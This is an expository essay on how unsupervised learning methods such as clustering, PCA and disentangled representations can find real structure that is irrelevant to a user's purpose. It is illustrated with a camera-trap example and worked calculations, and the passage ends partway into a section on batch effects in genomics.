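# Patterns that are real but irrelevant: how unsupervised learning can miss the purpose it is used for

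## What makes a pattern real, and what makes it relevant

Unsupervised learning is the part of machine learning that finds structure in unlabelled data, meaning examples without the answer a user wants predicted. Astronomers use it to group stars by their chemistry, geneticists to find common patterns of gene expression, and manufacturers to detect defective products. Much of its appeal is that raw data usually cost far less than labels. However, the structure it finds can be real but irrelevant to the user's task.

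Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, distinguish supervised from unsupervised learning by whether the method has a response variable. A supervised method has one, such as a species name attached to each photograph, and learns to predict it from the inputs with little error. An unsupervised method has no such variable and instead builds a description of the data, such as a set of groups or a few dimensions that capture most of the variation. Self-supervised learning combines elements of both. *Evolutionary Machine Learning meets Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) explains that it makes artificial labels from the input itself. For example, a programmer might hide part of each photograph and train a model to fill the gap. Nobody has to say what the photograph shows, so the weakness described above applies to self-supervised methods too.

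Every learning method has an objective, the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. In the gap-filling case, the objective is the error in the filled-in patch. Many trained models also compute a representation of each input, a list of numbers that engineers use to build later systems. A downstream task is a later job that uses a representation learned without labels for that job.

Researchers often use a linear probe to see what a representation contains. They freeze the model, train a simple classifier on its output with some labelled examples, and measure the accuracy on examples held back. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced this method as a way to study the layers inside a neural network. *Morphology classification for galaxies in the Kilo Degree Survey* (2026) applies it to galaxy shapes and treats test accuracy as a direct proxy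 for feature quality. But this accuracy measures quality only for one set of labels, and a probe for a different property could give the opposite result for the same features.

### Two patterns in one set of photographs

Imagine a collection of photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. Half the photographs show deer and half show foxes. Half date from the day and half from the night, and the two properties are independent, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the collection. Nobody has labelled anything. An unsupervised method that has to sort the photographs into two groups could reasonably return deer and foxes, or day and night. (Which one it does return depends on the method and on how large each difference is in the pixels.)

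A biologist who wants to count deer in a set of photographs needs to know which species each one shows. For her, the time of day is a nuisance feature, meaning that it varies in the data but has no bearing on her target. For a technician who uses the same photographs to check whether the night flash works, the time of day is the target and the species is a nuisance feature.

Something close to this happens with real photographs. Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted (2026), in *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*, took 139,111 pictures of 60 species, each cropped to the animal, and ran random subsets of them through existing vision models and clustering algorithms. Their best fully unsupervised combination separated the species well, scoring 0.943 on the V-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when each cluster contains one species and each species stays in one cluster.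 They then used a setting that splits the data much more finely and got between 211 and 270 clusters for 30 mammal species. One of the researchers inspected 643 of the resulting sub-clusters, from seven species. The images shared a biological trait such as age or sex in 165 of them, and a type of image, a scene or a viewpoint in 128 (20%). Infrared night pictures of wolves formed their own cluster in all ten runs.

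This differs considerably from the invented example, because species was the dominant pattern and night appeared mainly as a subdivision within it. Cropping probably helped by removing much of the background. The count also relies on one person's visual judgment, and Markoff and colleagues call that part of the work exploratory. They suggest that ecologists could use the night and snow clusters to filter images by conditions, and they do not treat these clusters as errors. This is roughly the technician's view.

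### Real patterns

A pattern is real, in the sense used here, if it reappears in new data from the same source. Chang and colleagues describe the ideal check as a follow-up experiment in which researchers collect new data and see whether the same finding appears. Because that is often too expensive, they recommend splitting the existing data at the outset. To check clusters, the analyst clusters the training part and the test part separately, then trains a classifier to predict the cluster labels of the training part. She applies the classifier to the test part and counts how often its predictions agree with the clusters found there. High agreement is evidence that the grouping generalises.

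They distinguish this from stability, meaning whether a result survives small disturbances such as dropping some observations, adding noise or changing a setting. Markoff and colleagues use roughly this kind of check. Their wolf clusters reappeared in different random subsets of the pool, and the night cluster included photographs from 55 camera locations. They therefore interpret the night cluster as visual structure in the data rather than an accident of sampling or a feature of one site. New photographs would be a stronger test, but the inference seems sound.

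The day/night split in the invented collection would pass any of these checks. Next month's photographs from the same cameras will again be half dark, and a classifier will easily separate them. The biologist can therefore validate the grouping correctly and still have no use for it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that modern methods can generate findings that are not scientifically relevant in context, and they want people who know the field to judge the results.

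### Relevant patterns

Relevance needs a second ingredient, the target. A pattern is relevant to a target if it carries information about it, and information theory supplies a measure. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Write C for the group in which a method puts a photograph and Y for the target. Then

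I(C;Y) = Σ p(c,y) log₂ [ p(c,y) / ( p(c) p(y) ) ],

where the sum runs over every combination of group and target value. The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if group and target were unrelated.

When the split is day/night and the target is species, each of the four combinations has probability 1/4, and chance alone would also give 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the total is 0 bits. Knowing that a photograph comes from the night group does not help the biologist identify the species. With a perfect species split, only two combinations occur, each with probability 1/2 where chance would give 1/4. The fraction is 2, its logarithm is 1, and the total is 1 bit, the maximum possible for two equally common species. Imperfect splits fall in between. If each group is 90% one species, the total is about 0.53 bits.

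This definition has two limitations. First, it considers one pattern at a time, but patterns can matter jointly. Suppose deer come out brighter than foxes under the flash and darker than foxes in daylight. The animal's brightness alone then gives 0 bits about species, and so does the time of day, yet the two together determine the species. Discarding a nuisance feature can therefore lose relevant information. Second, the definition counts any positive amount of information as relevant. If 80% of the fox pictures but only 20% of the deer pictures were taken at night, the time of day would carry about 0.28 bits about species. It would be statistically relevant, even though it isn't what the biologist meant by a fox.

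Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned this idea of relevance into an objective. Let X be the original signal, here the photograph, and let X̃ be a compressed code for it, such as a group number. Their method chooses the code that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

I(X̃;X) − β I(X̃;Y).

The term on the left is the amount of detail the code keeps about the photograph, which should be small. The term on the right is the amount of information the code gives about Y, which they call the relevance variable, and this should be large. The number β sets how much weight the second term gets relative to the first. At β = 0 only the first term counts, so the best code puts everything in one group. As β rises, detail that bears on Y becomes worth keeping. The invented collection is simple enough to work out four possible codes by hand.

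| Code | Bits kept about the photograph | Objective if Y is species | Objective if Y is time of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Day / night | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Deer / fox | 1 | 1 − β | 1 |
| All four combinations | 2 | 2 − β | 2 − β |

With β at 2 and species as the relevance variable Y, deer/fox has the best value of the four, −1, and day/night has the worst, +1. If Y is the time of day instead, the two swap values, even though the photographs are the same.

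So the objective works only once somebody has chosen Y. Tishby and colleagues make this point with the example of recorded speech, where the relevance variable might be the transcript or the speaker's identity, depending on the goal. The method also assumes access to the joint distribution of X and Y. In practice, this means photographs paired with species names, which unlabelled data do not include. The older theory of lossy compression does not avoid the problem, because it requires a distortion function, a rule for how bad each kind of error is. Tishby and colleagues point out that an arbitrary choice of that rule is an arbitrary choice of features.

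Measuring relevance requires a target, whether or not mutual information is the right measure. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a review, remarks that intuition seems to have motivated the use of mutual information, and that a firmer link to coding theory came only later.

### Overfitting, shortcuts and distribution shift

Learning a real but irrelevant pattern superficially resembles several better-known failures in machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts these failures by the test that exposes them. Overfitting shows up first, because an overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples and fails on new examples from the same source. Its pattern is not real in the sense used here. The difference between day and night persists in new data, so the usual remedies for overfitting do not address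 it.

A model that relies on a shortcut can still do well on new data if the same correlation holds there. In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned to use location, which correlated with the labels, instead of shape. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a shortcut as a model basing its decision on a correlation between the target and a feature that is not relevant to the intended task. Its running example is a classifier that separates landbirds from waterbirds by the background, which the paper notes would be the relevant feature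 if someone wanted to classify by habitat.

Labels therefore filter out some unwanted cues, but not all. They cannot separate the intended cue from another that goes along with it, but a learner has no reason to rely on a cue that carries no information about the labels, alone or in combination with others. A supervised model trained on species labels for the invented photographs would gain nothing from the time of day by itself. An unsupervised method has no such filter, so it can settle on a pattern that carries 0 bits of information about the target. Both problems can occur together when a downstream classifier inherits an irrelevant cue from the representation beneath it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports this in image models.

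Distribution shift means that the data change after training. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) assembled a benchmark from 546 fixed cameras where seasons, vegetation and the mix of animals change over time. They updated a biological vision model on the labelled photographs gathered so far and tested it on the next stretch of time. For 20 cameras with individually reported results, plain retraining cut average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%. Shift was only part of the cause, since the training data were also scarce and dominated by a few species, and a more careful training recipe raised the average to 82.2%. Unlike a model hurt by shift, a day/night grouping fails the biologist from the start, even if the data never change.

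### Two senses of data quality

A natural response to a useless result is to ask for better data, but "better" can mean two things. Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, studied what quality meant to people who use data rather than to those who design databases, and their framework is still the common starting point. Besides categories for presentation and access, it has one for intrinsic quality, which data have in their own right, and one for contextual quality, which depends on the task. *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (2024) keeps the distinction between intrinsic and contextual quality, describing the first as something an analyst can assess by measuring attributes of the data against given references, and the second as whether the data fit the project's needs and goals.

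Intrinsic faults in unlabelled photographs include blur, duplicates and stamps that the camera prints on the image. An engineer can look for these without knowing what the photographs are for. Markoff and colleagues filtered out many frames with no animal in them. The cameras fire in bursts, and the animal may appear in only one or two shots.

Fitness for a purpose is harder to judge, because inspecting the files cannot reveal it. A thousand sharp daytime photographs with no duplicates or stamps may serve the biologist very well, but they are useless for testing a night flash. Similarly, Scheurer, Porzel and colleagues (2026) say in *The Data Hospital* that a research dataset may be good enough for an exploratory analysis but inadequate for a causal study. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and holds that quality is always a relation between a dataset and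 a use, never an intrinsic property.

The stronger view has some merit, because even the obvious faults depend partly on purpose. Markoff and colleagues kept images of blurred, dark and partly hidden animals, since they wanted data like those from real cameras. A technician can use the clock time printed on an image as a label, though a biologist would treat it as clutter. The division is still useful in practice, because removing duplicates and stamps makes sense for most purposes and leaves the day/night pattern intact.

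Judging whether a pattern fits its purpose requires stating that purpose precisely enough to check. Chang and colleagues make this the first step of their workflow, along with planning data collection. They say researchers asking which features go with "vulnerability" in a group of patients must first replace that word with something measurable, such as time to death or level of symptoms.

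## Why the data alone cannot say which pattern matters

Suppose the biologist and the technician run the same clustering program on the camera-trap photographs, with the same settings, and each asks for two groups. One wants the photographs grouped by species and the other by time of day, but the input contains no information about these aims, so the program returns the same two groups to both. A short calculation shows how far the result must fall short for at least one of them.

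### A limit on serving two purposes

The agreement between a split and a target is the share of photographs in the correct group, using whichever names for the two groups fit the target best. A perfect split has an agreement of 1, and a useless one has 0.5.

Suppose group 1 means "deer" to the biologist and "day" to the technician, while group 2 means "fox" and "night". A daytime deer in group 1 is correct for both people, and so is a night-time fox in group 2. But a night-time deer is correct for only one of them in either group, because the biologist wants it in group 1 and the technician wants it in group 2. The same holds for a daytime fox. So half of the photographs can be correct for both people, and the other half are always correct for exactly one.

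In symbols, let a, b, c and d be the shares of daytime deer, night-time deer, daytime foxes and night-time foxes that the program puts in group 1. Each of the four cells holds a quarter of the photographs, so the agreement with species, S, and with time of day, T, are

S = ¼ [ a + b + (1 − c) + (1 − d) ]
T = ¼ [ a + (1 − b) + c + (1 − d) ].

When we add them, b and c cancel, which leaves

S + T = ¼ [ 2a + 2(1 − d) + 2 ] ≤ 1.5.

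The same steps give the same limit if "night" is the better name for group 1, except that a and d cancel. A perfect species split has S = 1, so its agreement with time of day is 0.5, the level expected by chance.

| Split | Agreement with species | Agreement with time of day | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer / fox | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Day / night | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Daytime deer / everything else | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
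| Random halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Many clustering programs start from random numbers and can return different groups on different runs, but the limit applies to every run and therefore to the average over runs. Collecting more photographs doesn't remove the limit either, because the argument depends only on the proportions of the four cells.

The biologist could try ten programs and keep the one that returns deer and foxes. That would work, but she would have to recognise the animals in the photographs, so she would be supplying the target herself. The limit applies to methods that receive only the data. Such a method could still serve her perfectly, but it would then be useless to the technician.

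### If every property counts equally

Even grouping photographs by overall similarity requires somebody to decide which properties count. The ugly duckling theorem, which Satosi Watanabe derived in 1969, shows that without this decision, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. The name comes from Andersen's story.

A property, or predicate, can be treated as the set of objects that have it. With n objects there are 2ⁿ such sets. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) states that two given objects are always together in 2ⁿ⁻² of these sets, whatever the objects are. This is because each of the other n − 2 objects can be in or out of a set that contains both.

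Take four photographs, one from each cell. There are 16 possible predicates, and any two photographs share four. The daytime deer and the night-time deer share "deer", "deer or taken by day", "deer or taken by night", and the predicate that covers all four photographs. The daytime deer and the night-time fox have neither species nor time in common, but they also share four:

- "a daytime deer or a night-time fox"
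- "deer or taken by night"
- "fox or taken by day"
- the predicate that covers everything.

The property "a daytime deer or a night-time fox" can be simple, even though it sounds contrived. If deer are darker than foxes by day and brighter under the flash, as in the earlier example, the property is just "the animal looks dark", which a light meter could detect more easily than it could detect a deer. In a vocabulary built from "dark" and "day", "deer" needs the longer description, "dark by day or bright by night". Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, groups his ugly duckling with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", a word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Both examples show that a judgment that seems to rest on the objects can depend on the vocabulary.

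Giving some predicates more weight than others breaks the tie. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* does this by favouring predicates that a short computer program can generate. That rule is reasonable, but a program's length depends on the language and on which measurements the program can use. For a few simple predicates, these choices can easily determine the ranking.

The theorem shows that clustering methods need an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a method prefer one pattern over another that fits the data equally well. This bias may or may not suit the user's purpose. The theorem doesn't describe how practical methods fail, because none of them counts all predicates equally.

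### Axioms for clustering

Perhaps some general principles of good clustering could supply the right bias. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, tested a version of this idea. He considered functions that take a set of points, with a distance between each pair, and return a partition of the points into clusters. He proposed three requirements:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the clusters unchanged.
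- Consistency: shrinking distances within clusters and stretching distances between clusters leaves the clusters unchanged.
- Richness: for every possible partition, there are some distances that produce it.

No clustering function satisfies all three conditions, though each seems modest. Richness implies that some set of distances D puts every point in its own cluster, and that another set E produces a different partition. We can multiply E by a number large enough that each distance exceeds the corresponding one in D. Scale invariance implies that the enlarged E still produces the same partition as E. But all distances under D are between clusters, so going from D to the enlarged E only stretches distances between clusters. Consistency therefore requires the enlarged E to keep every point in its own cluster, which contradicts the partition E produces.

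Ackerman and Ben-David argue in *Measures of Clustering Quality* that the contradiction comes largely from Kleinberg's formalism, although people often read it as proof that nobody can define clustering. They object mainly to his consistency axiom. If six good clusters move apart, some much further than others, the data can look more like three clusters than six, even though the axiom permits the change. The six clusters have not got worse, but the axiom forbids the function from switching to the better alternative.

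Ackerman and Ben-David therefore look for a measure that scores any proposed clustering, rather than a function that returns the one correct clustering. Consistency then requires only that a clustering's score not fall when points in the same cluster move closer together and points in different clusters move farther apart. Other clusterings may gain more from the same change. The three axioms are then compatible, and Ackerman and Ben-David give several measures that satisfy them. They add a fourth axiom, isomorphism invariance, which requires the score to depend on the distances between points and not on the identity of individual points.

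This seems a convincing answer to the claim that clustering is incoherent, but it doesn't help the biologist, as one of the paper's own measures shows. "Weakest link" divides the largest step needed to travel between points inside a cluster by the shortest distance between clusters, so lower values are better. If four photographs, one from each cell, are placed at the corners of a rectangle, with day and night 3 units apart and deer and foxes 1 unit apart, then day/night scores 1/3 and deer/fox scores 3, which makes day/night the better clustering. Swapping the two lengths swaps the scores. Scale invariance doesn't rule this out, because it covers stretching all distances together, not stretching one feature relative to another.

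If the rectangle is a square, swapping the night-time deer with the daytime fox preserves all the distances and turns one split into the other. Every measure that satisfies the fourth axiom must therefore give the two splits the same score.

Kleinberg's theorem is also weaker support for the general argument than it appears. A program that must return exactly two groups violates richness, so the theorem doesn't apply to the photographs. The conflict between the biologist and the technician would exist even if his three axioms were compatible. Ackerman and Ben-David acknowledge that "clustering" has no agreed meaning against which to check whether a set of axioms is complete.

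### Separating the factors behind the data

A clustering program has to produce a single partition. A more ambitious approach would recover all the factors behind the photographs and give each its own number, so that the biologist could use one and the technician another. Researchers call this a disentangled representation. Changing one factor, such as the size of the animal, should change only one number.

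Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data alone, unless it makes assumptions about the data. Two factors are enough to see why. Let s be the size of the animal and l the level of light, each on a scale that gives it a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and let the two be independent. Now define

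u = (s + l)/√2 and v = (s − l)/√2.

Plotted against each other, s and l form a round cloud, and u and v form the same cloud after a rotation and a reflection. So u and v are also independent and standard normal. A second world in which u and v were drawn first, and size and light were calculated from them, would produce the same photographs in the same proportions. A representation that lists s and l separately is disentangled in the first world but entangled in the second, because there a change in u alone moves both numbers. A method that receives only photographs cannot determine which world they came from.

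Locatello and colleagues extend this construction to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. They transform each factor so that it is normally distributed, rotate the result so that every new factor depends on all the old ones, and convert back. Infinitely many rotations work. As *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out, even unlimited unlabelled data would not help, although some simple supervised methods would succeed with unlimited labelled data.

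The theorem concerns arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that favours the factors people care about. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image collections with known factors. They used six methods, with six settings of each method and 50 random starts per setting. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. After training, they used the known factors to score how well each model had separated them.

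The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in these scores on average. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, showed no clear pattern for identifying the good models. Borrowing settings from another collection did little better. Models chosen this way matched or beat a randomly chosen model 59.3% of the time, compared with 80.7% for models chosen using labels from the same collection.

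The experiment used fairly simple, mostly artificial images and covered one family of methods with a fixed network design, so it is weaker evidence about modern systems than the theorem is about the general problem. But it also showed a practical difficulty that the theorem does not address, which is that even when some runs produced a good representation, the researchers had no reliable way to find it without labels. A similar ambiguity arises in theorems about contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for truth inside language models without labels.

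Extra information can remove the ambiguity. Locatello and colleagues suggest three promising sources: knowing which examples belong together, the order of examples in time, and interaction with the environment. Suppose every photograph were paired with another that showed an animal of the same size in different light. Size would be constant within each pair, while u and v would both vary. The second world would no longer explain the data equally well, and a method could recover size by finding what stays the same within each pair.

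The factors a method can recover depend on how someone paired the photographs. Photographs from a single burst show the same animal in the same light, so pairing them might help to separate species and light from pose, but not from each other. To separate species from light, the biologist would need something like day and night photographs of the same tagged deer. Knowing that both show the same animal already gives her information about her target, even if nobody has labelled either one "deer".

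### Natural groups and useful groups

A critic could accept this mathematics and still argue that some groupings are natural and that a good method should find them. Philosophers call such groupings natural kinds, and the usual candidates are biological species and chemical elements.

Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that the true clusters depend on the context and the aim. In his example, the analyst knows the entire distribution, so more data would add nothing. The distribution is a mixture of five bell-shaped components, but it has only four peaks because two components share a centre. With a suitable threshold, it has three regions of high density. K-means, which represents each cluster by its average point, divides it into five parts that do not match the five components. All four descriptions of the distribution are exact. If an archive wants to show users one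 typical image per cluster, the k-means division may be the right one, even though it looks odd on a plot.

The choice of variables matters just as much. Hennig imagines a data set of students' marks and background information. A researcher might want to group the students by their science marks, their humanities marks, all their marks or their backgrounds, and no automatic technique can determine which grouping should interest the researcher.

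von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, draw a similar conclusion about algorithms. They hold that researchers should always study clustering in the context of its end use, and that different uses call for different ways of evaluating it. They would rather build a taxonomy of clustering problems than search for an algorithm that is best in every domain, which they consider impossible.

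Both positions allow that some groupings are better than others. Hennig doubts that calling a classification "natural" gives it special authority, but he takes seriously the experience that some distinctions seem inescapable. For example, researchers cannot make two populations interbreed by redefining a word. He distinguishes realist aims, where the researcher wants to discover structure that exists independently of her, from constructive aims, where she wants to divide the data for a practical reason. Even with a realist aim, she has to decide which real structure she is looking for.

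Even for species, which are among the best candidates for natural kinds, the data alone do not determine which clusters matter. Biologists often define a species by interbreeding, which most data sets do not record. Populations of one species may live far apart and differ genetically more than expected. An analyst may also find good clusters at several levels, such as subspecies, species, genera and families. She still has to specify which level she wants and how it should appear in her measurements.

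The idea of natural groups is probably most useful for narrowing down the possible groupings. It would rule out grouping photographs by whether their file numbers are odd. But it would not settle whether to group them by species or by time of day, because the difference between day and night is as independent of human opinion as the difference between deer and foxes.

### When strong structure is useful structure

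A more practical reply, which has some merit, is that the ambiguity rarely matters because the categories people want often coincide with the strongest structure in the data. When Markoff and colleagues clustered animal photographs without any labels, the photographs separated well by species. Hennig expects a real grouping that shows up clearly in the data to serve many practical aims. A company can divide its customers into market segments whether or not they form distinct groups, but if they do, it should want to know.

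The 1.5 limit can be extended to cover this case. Suppose that the two targets coincide on a share q of the photographs, where q is at least one half, with names matched as well as possible. The same argument then gives

S + T ≤ 1 + q.

If 80% of the fox pictures and 20% of the deer pictures were taken at night, q is 0.8 and the limit rises to 1.8. A perfect day/night split would then sort 80% of the photographs correctly by species. At q = 1 the two targets are the same split, and the conflict disappears. So the reply is right to the extent that the pattern a method finds matches the pattern the user wants.

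Clustering is likely to recover the target when the target affects many of the measured features at once, as species affects an animal's shape, size and coat, and when little else varies as much. It fails when the target has little effect on those features. Hennig gives the example of an attitude survey. The distinction between men and women is meaningful, but they may give much the same answers, in which case no clustering of the answers will recover it.

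How strong a pattern is also depends on the method. Salience is how strongly a given method favours a feature on given data, and it may not match what a person would notice first. As the rectangle of photographs showed, changing the units can reverse which feature is more salient.

Evidence for the reply usually comes from data sets with known classes, where researchers check whether a method recovers them. Hennig thinks the field overuses such tests. The known classes may not form clusters, and the data may contain other real classes. Success on such a test is therefore informative about a new data set only if the unknown target there resembles the known classes in the relevant ways, and checking that requires knowing something about the target.

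### Keeping everything for later

The remaining reply is that a method could keep all the information in the data and leave the choice of pattern until the task is known. Locatello and colleagues describe this as one of the hopes behind disentangled representations, which should hold all that information in a compact form, independent of any task.

If the program sorts the invented photographs into four groups instead of two, the biologist can label one photograph from each group and merge the groups that contain the same species. The technician can do the same for time of day, and both get perfect splits. The 1.5 limit doesn't apply here because it is for a single split that has to serve both people.

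The program could instead return three candidate splits: deer/fox, day/night and dark/bright. With so few candidates, three well-chosen labels would be enough to show which one the biologist wants. For example, if the biologist knows that one photograph shows a daytime deer, another a daytime fox and a third a night-time fox, only the deer/fox split separates the deer from both foxes.

The number of groups grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty independent yes/no features produce 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations, more than seven for every photograph in the collection that Markoff and colleagues used. Most groups would be empty, and nobody could label them one by one. A representation avoids this problem by recording the twenty features as twenty numbers, so it suits the idea much better than a clustering does.

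But information can be present in a representation and still be hard to use. Suppose the representation has one number for time of day and one for the animal's brightness, each with two values. If deer are again dark by day and bright by night, and foxes are the opposite, these two numbers fully determine the species. A linear probe on them would still reach at most 75% accuracy, because no straight line puts both kinds of deer on one side and both kinds of fox on the other. The original photographs are the extreme case, since they contain all the information that any representation of them could, but having them does not help the biologist.

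Entanglement alone need not cause this problem. In the example with size and light, s is (u + v)/√2, so a linear probe can recover size from u and v as easily as from s and l. But the general construction can also transform the factors nonlinearly, and then a linear probe may fail. Locatello and colleagues looked for a practical benefit of disentanglement by comparing accuracy after training on 100 labelled examples with accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably need fewer labels. The researchers advise caution about this result because few of their models were well disentangled.

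So keeping every feature is a good strategy if the representation has room for them all, the later user has some labels, and her classifier can extract what she needs. It doesn't work when the grouping is the final product. Even a large representation may lose the information about species, because training can discard features that aren't needed to meet the objective. Researchers have measured this loss in contrastive learning.

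## Principal components and clusters: why the largest differences are found first

Principal component analysis and k-means are two of the most widely used unsupervised methods, and their objectives are simple enough to work through by hand. For the camera-trap photographs, we can therefore calculate which pattern each method will find and how much worse the other pattern scores on that method's objective.

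Suppose software has reduced each photograph to two numbers, brightness and a shape score. Brightness averages +3 by day and −3 by night, and the shape score averages +1 for deer and −1 for foxes. Individual photographs vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both features. As before, each combination of species and time makes up a quarter of the collection.

The shape score alone would let the biologist identify 97.7% of the animals correctly. If she calls every photograph with a positive score a deer, she makes a mistake only when the scatter moves a photograph's score more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens 2.3% of the time.

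### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises many measurements with a few new ones, each a weighted sum of the originals. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the average of each feature, so that the data are centred on zero.
2. Take a direction w, which is a list of weights whose squares add up to 1. Each photograph x then has a score w·x, its position along that direction.
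3. Find the direction whose scores have the largest variance. This is the first principal component.
4. Repeat the search among directions at right angles to those already found.

In symbols, the first component maximises

(1/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ)² = wᵀCw, subject to w·w = 1,

where n is the number of photographs and C is the covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. The condition on w is necessary because otherwise doubling all the weights would quadruple the variance. The solutions satisfy Cw = λw, which means that w is an eigenvector of C and λ is the variance along it. The first component is the eigenvector with the largest λ.

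For the photographs, the variance of brightness is 3² + 0.5² = 9.25 and the variance of shape is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. The two features are independent, so their covariance is zero. A direction at an angle θ to the brightness axis therefore has variance

9.25 cos²θ + 1.25 sin²θ = 1.25 + 8 cos²θ.

The variance is largest when θ is zero, so the first component is brightness alone. It accounts for 9.25 of the total variance of 10.5, or 88%.

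If the biologist keeps only this component, she can do no better than guess the species. The second component is the shape score, so she loses nothing by keeping both. But analysts often decide how many components to keep by treating the share of variance as a measure of importance. Here, that could lead her to drop the second component, which has only 12% of the variance but all the information about species.

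### K-means

K-means sorts examples into k clusters, where the user chooses k in advance. Each cluster has a centre, which is the average of its members. The objective is the total squared distance between the examples and the centres of their clusters:

J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m₍c(i)₎‖²,

where c(i) is the cluster that contains photograph i and m₍c(i)₎ is the centre of that cluster. The usual algorithm starts from k arbitrary centres and alternates between two steps. It assigns every example to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its new members. Neither step can increase J, so the algorithm eventually settles, although not always at the lowest possible value.

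With k set to 2, a split by brightness puts the centres at +3 and −3 on the brightness axis and at zero on the shape axis. Within each cluster, brightness varies only by its scatter, which contributes 0.25, but shape keeps its full variance of 1.25, so the average squared distance from a photograph to its centre is about 1.5. A split by shape leaves the full brightness variance of 9.25 inside each cluster, plus about 0.25 for the scatter in shape, for an average of about 9.5. Two-means minimises this average, so it strongly favours the split between day and night.

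The total variance is 10.5 for either split, so minimising the variance within clusters is the same as maximising the variance between them. The variance between clusters is 9 for day/night and about 1 for deer/fox. These are the squares of 3 and 1, so a difference three times as large counts nine times as much.

Starting the algorithm from the correct species groups wouldn't help. In a real sample, the deer and the foxes would never have exactly the same average brightness. With these numbers, each round of the algorithm roughly doubles a small imbalance until the clusters separate day from night. Running the program many times and keeping the result with the lowest J wouldn't help either, because the day/night split has the lowest J.

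### Changing the units

Standardising the features, the usual remedy for differences in scale, does not recover the species split. It divides each feature by its own standard deviation so that all of them have variance 1, which removes the advantage brightness gets from its larger numbers.

| Features | First principal component | Two-means, split by brightness | Two-means, split by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
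| Original units | Brightness (88%) | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| Standardised | Tie | 1.03 | 1.19 |
| Brightness divided by ten | Shape (93%) | 1.25 | 0.33 |

Two-means still splits the data by brightness after standardising because the brightness values fall into two tighter groups than the shape values do. About 97% of the variance in brightness lies between day and night, while only about 81% of the variance in shape lies between the two groups that a threshold on shape produces. Standardising makes the variances equal but doesn't change these percentages.

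Standardising produces an exact tie for PCA, since every direction now has variance 1. In a real sample, any small chance correlation between the features would break the tie and produce a first component that weights brightness and shape equally. Splitting the photographs at zero on that component would identify the species correctly in about 71% of them.

Dividing brightness by ten reverses the result for both methods, but a smaller divisor is enough. PCA switches to shape once the analyst divides brightness by more than about 2.7, and two-means switches at about 3. Standardising is equivalent to dividing brightness by 2.7 relative to shape, so it leaves PCA at the point where it switches and two-means just short of it.

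Adding variables can have the same effect. If the software produced ten shape measurements instead of one, each with its own scatter, the species split would account for about 10 units of squared distance, compared with 9 for the day/night split. Both methods would then find the species split first, even in the original units.

An analyst who chooses units, variables and distances is therefore deciding what is relevant, knowingly or not. The biologist has good reason to scale down brightness, and the technician has equally good reason not to. Using the default settings is also a choice, and those settings may suit neither of them.

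Chang and colleagues report that unsupervised methods are extremely sensitive to preprocessing, and they recommend repeating an analysis with several reasonable choices to see which findings survive. They also expect a true discovery to appear across different methods and settings. These are sensible ways to check whether a pattern is real, but they can favour the wrong pattern for a particular purpose. Two-means separates day from night both before and after standardising, so choosing the result that most common defaults agree on would miss the pattern the biologist needs.

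They also warn that choosing settings because the results agree with prior knowledge introduces subjective bias. But the biologist needs prior knowledge to get the grouping she wants, so the best compromise is probably for her to choose the scale for a stated reason before she sees the clusters. Contrastive principal component analysis and constrained clustering let her supply such knowledge more directly.

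### Batch effects in genomics

Gene expression studies provide a well-documented real case. Such a study measures how active thousands of genes are in each tissue sample, and biologists often use PCA or clustering to see which samples resemble each other. However, a new lot of chemicals, a different machine or a change of staff can shift the readings for many genes at once. Biologists call these shifts batch effects. (Pathology images carry comparable signatures of the hospital that prepared them.)

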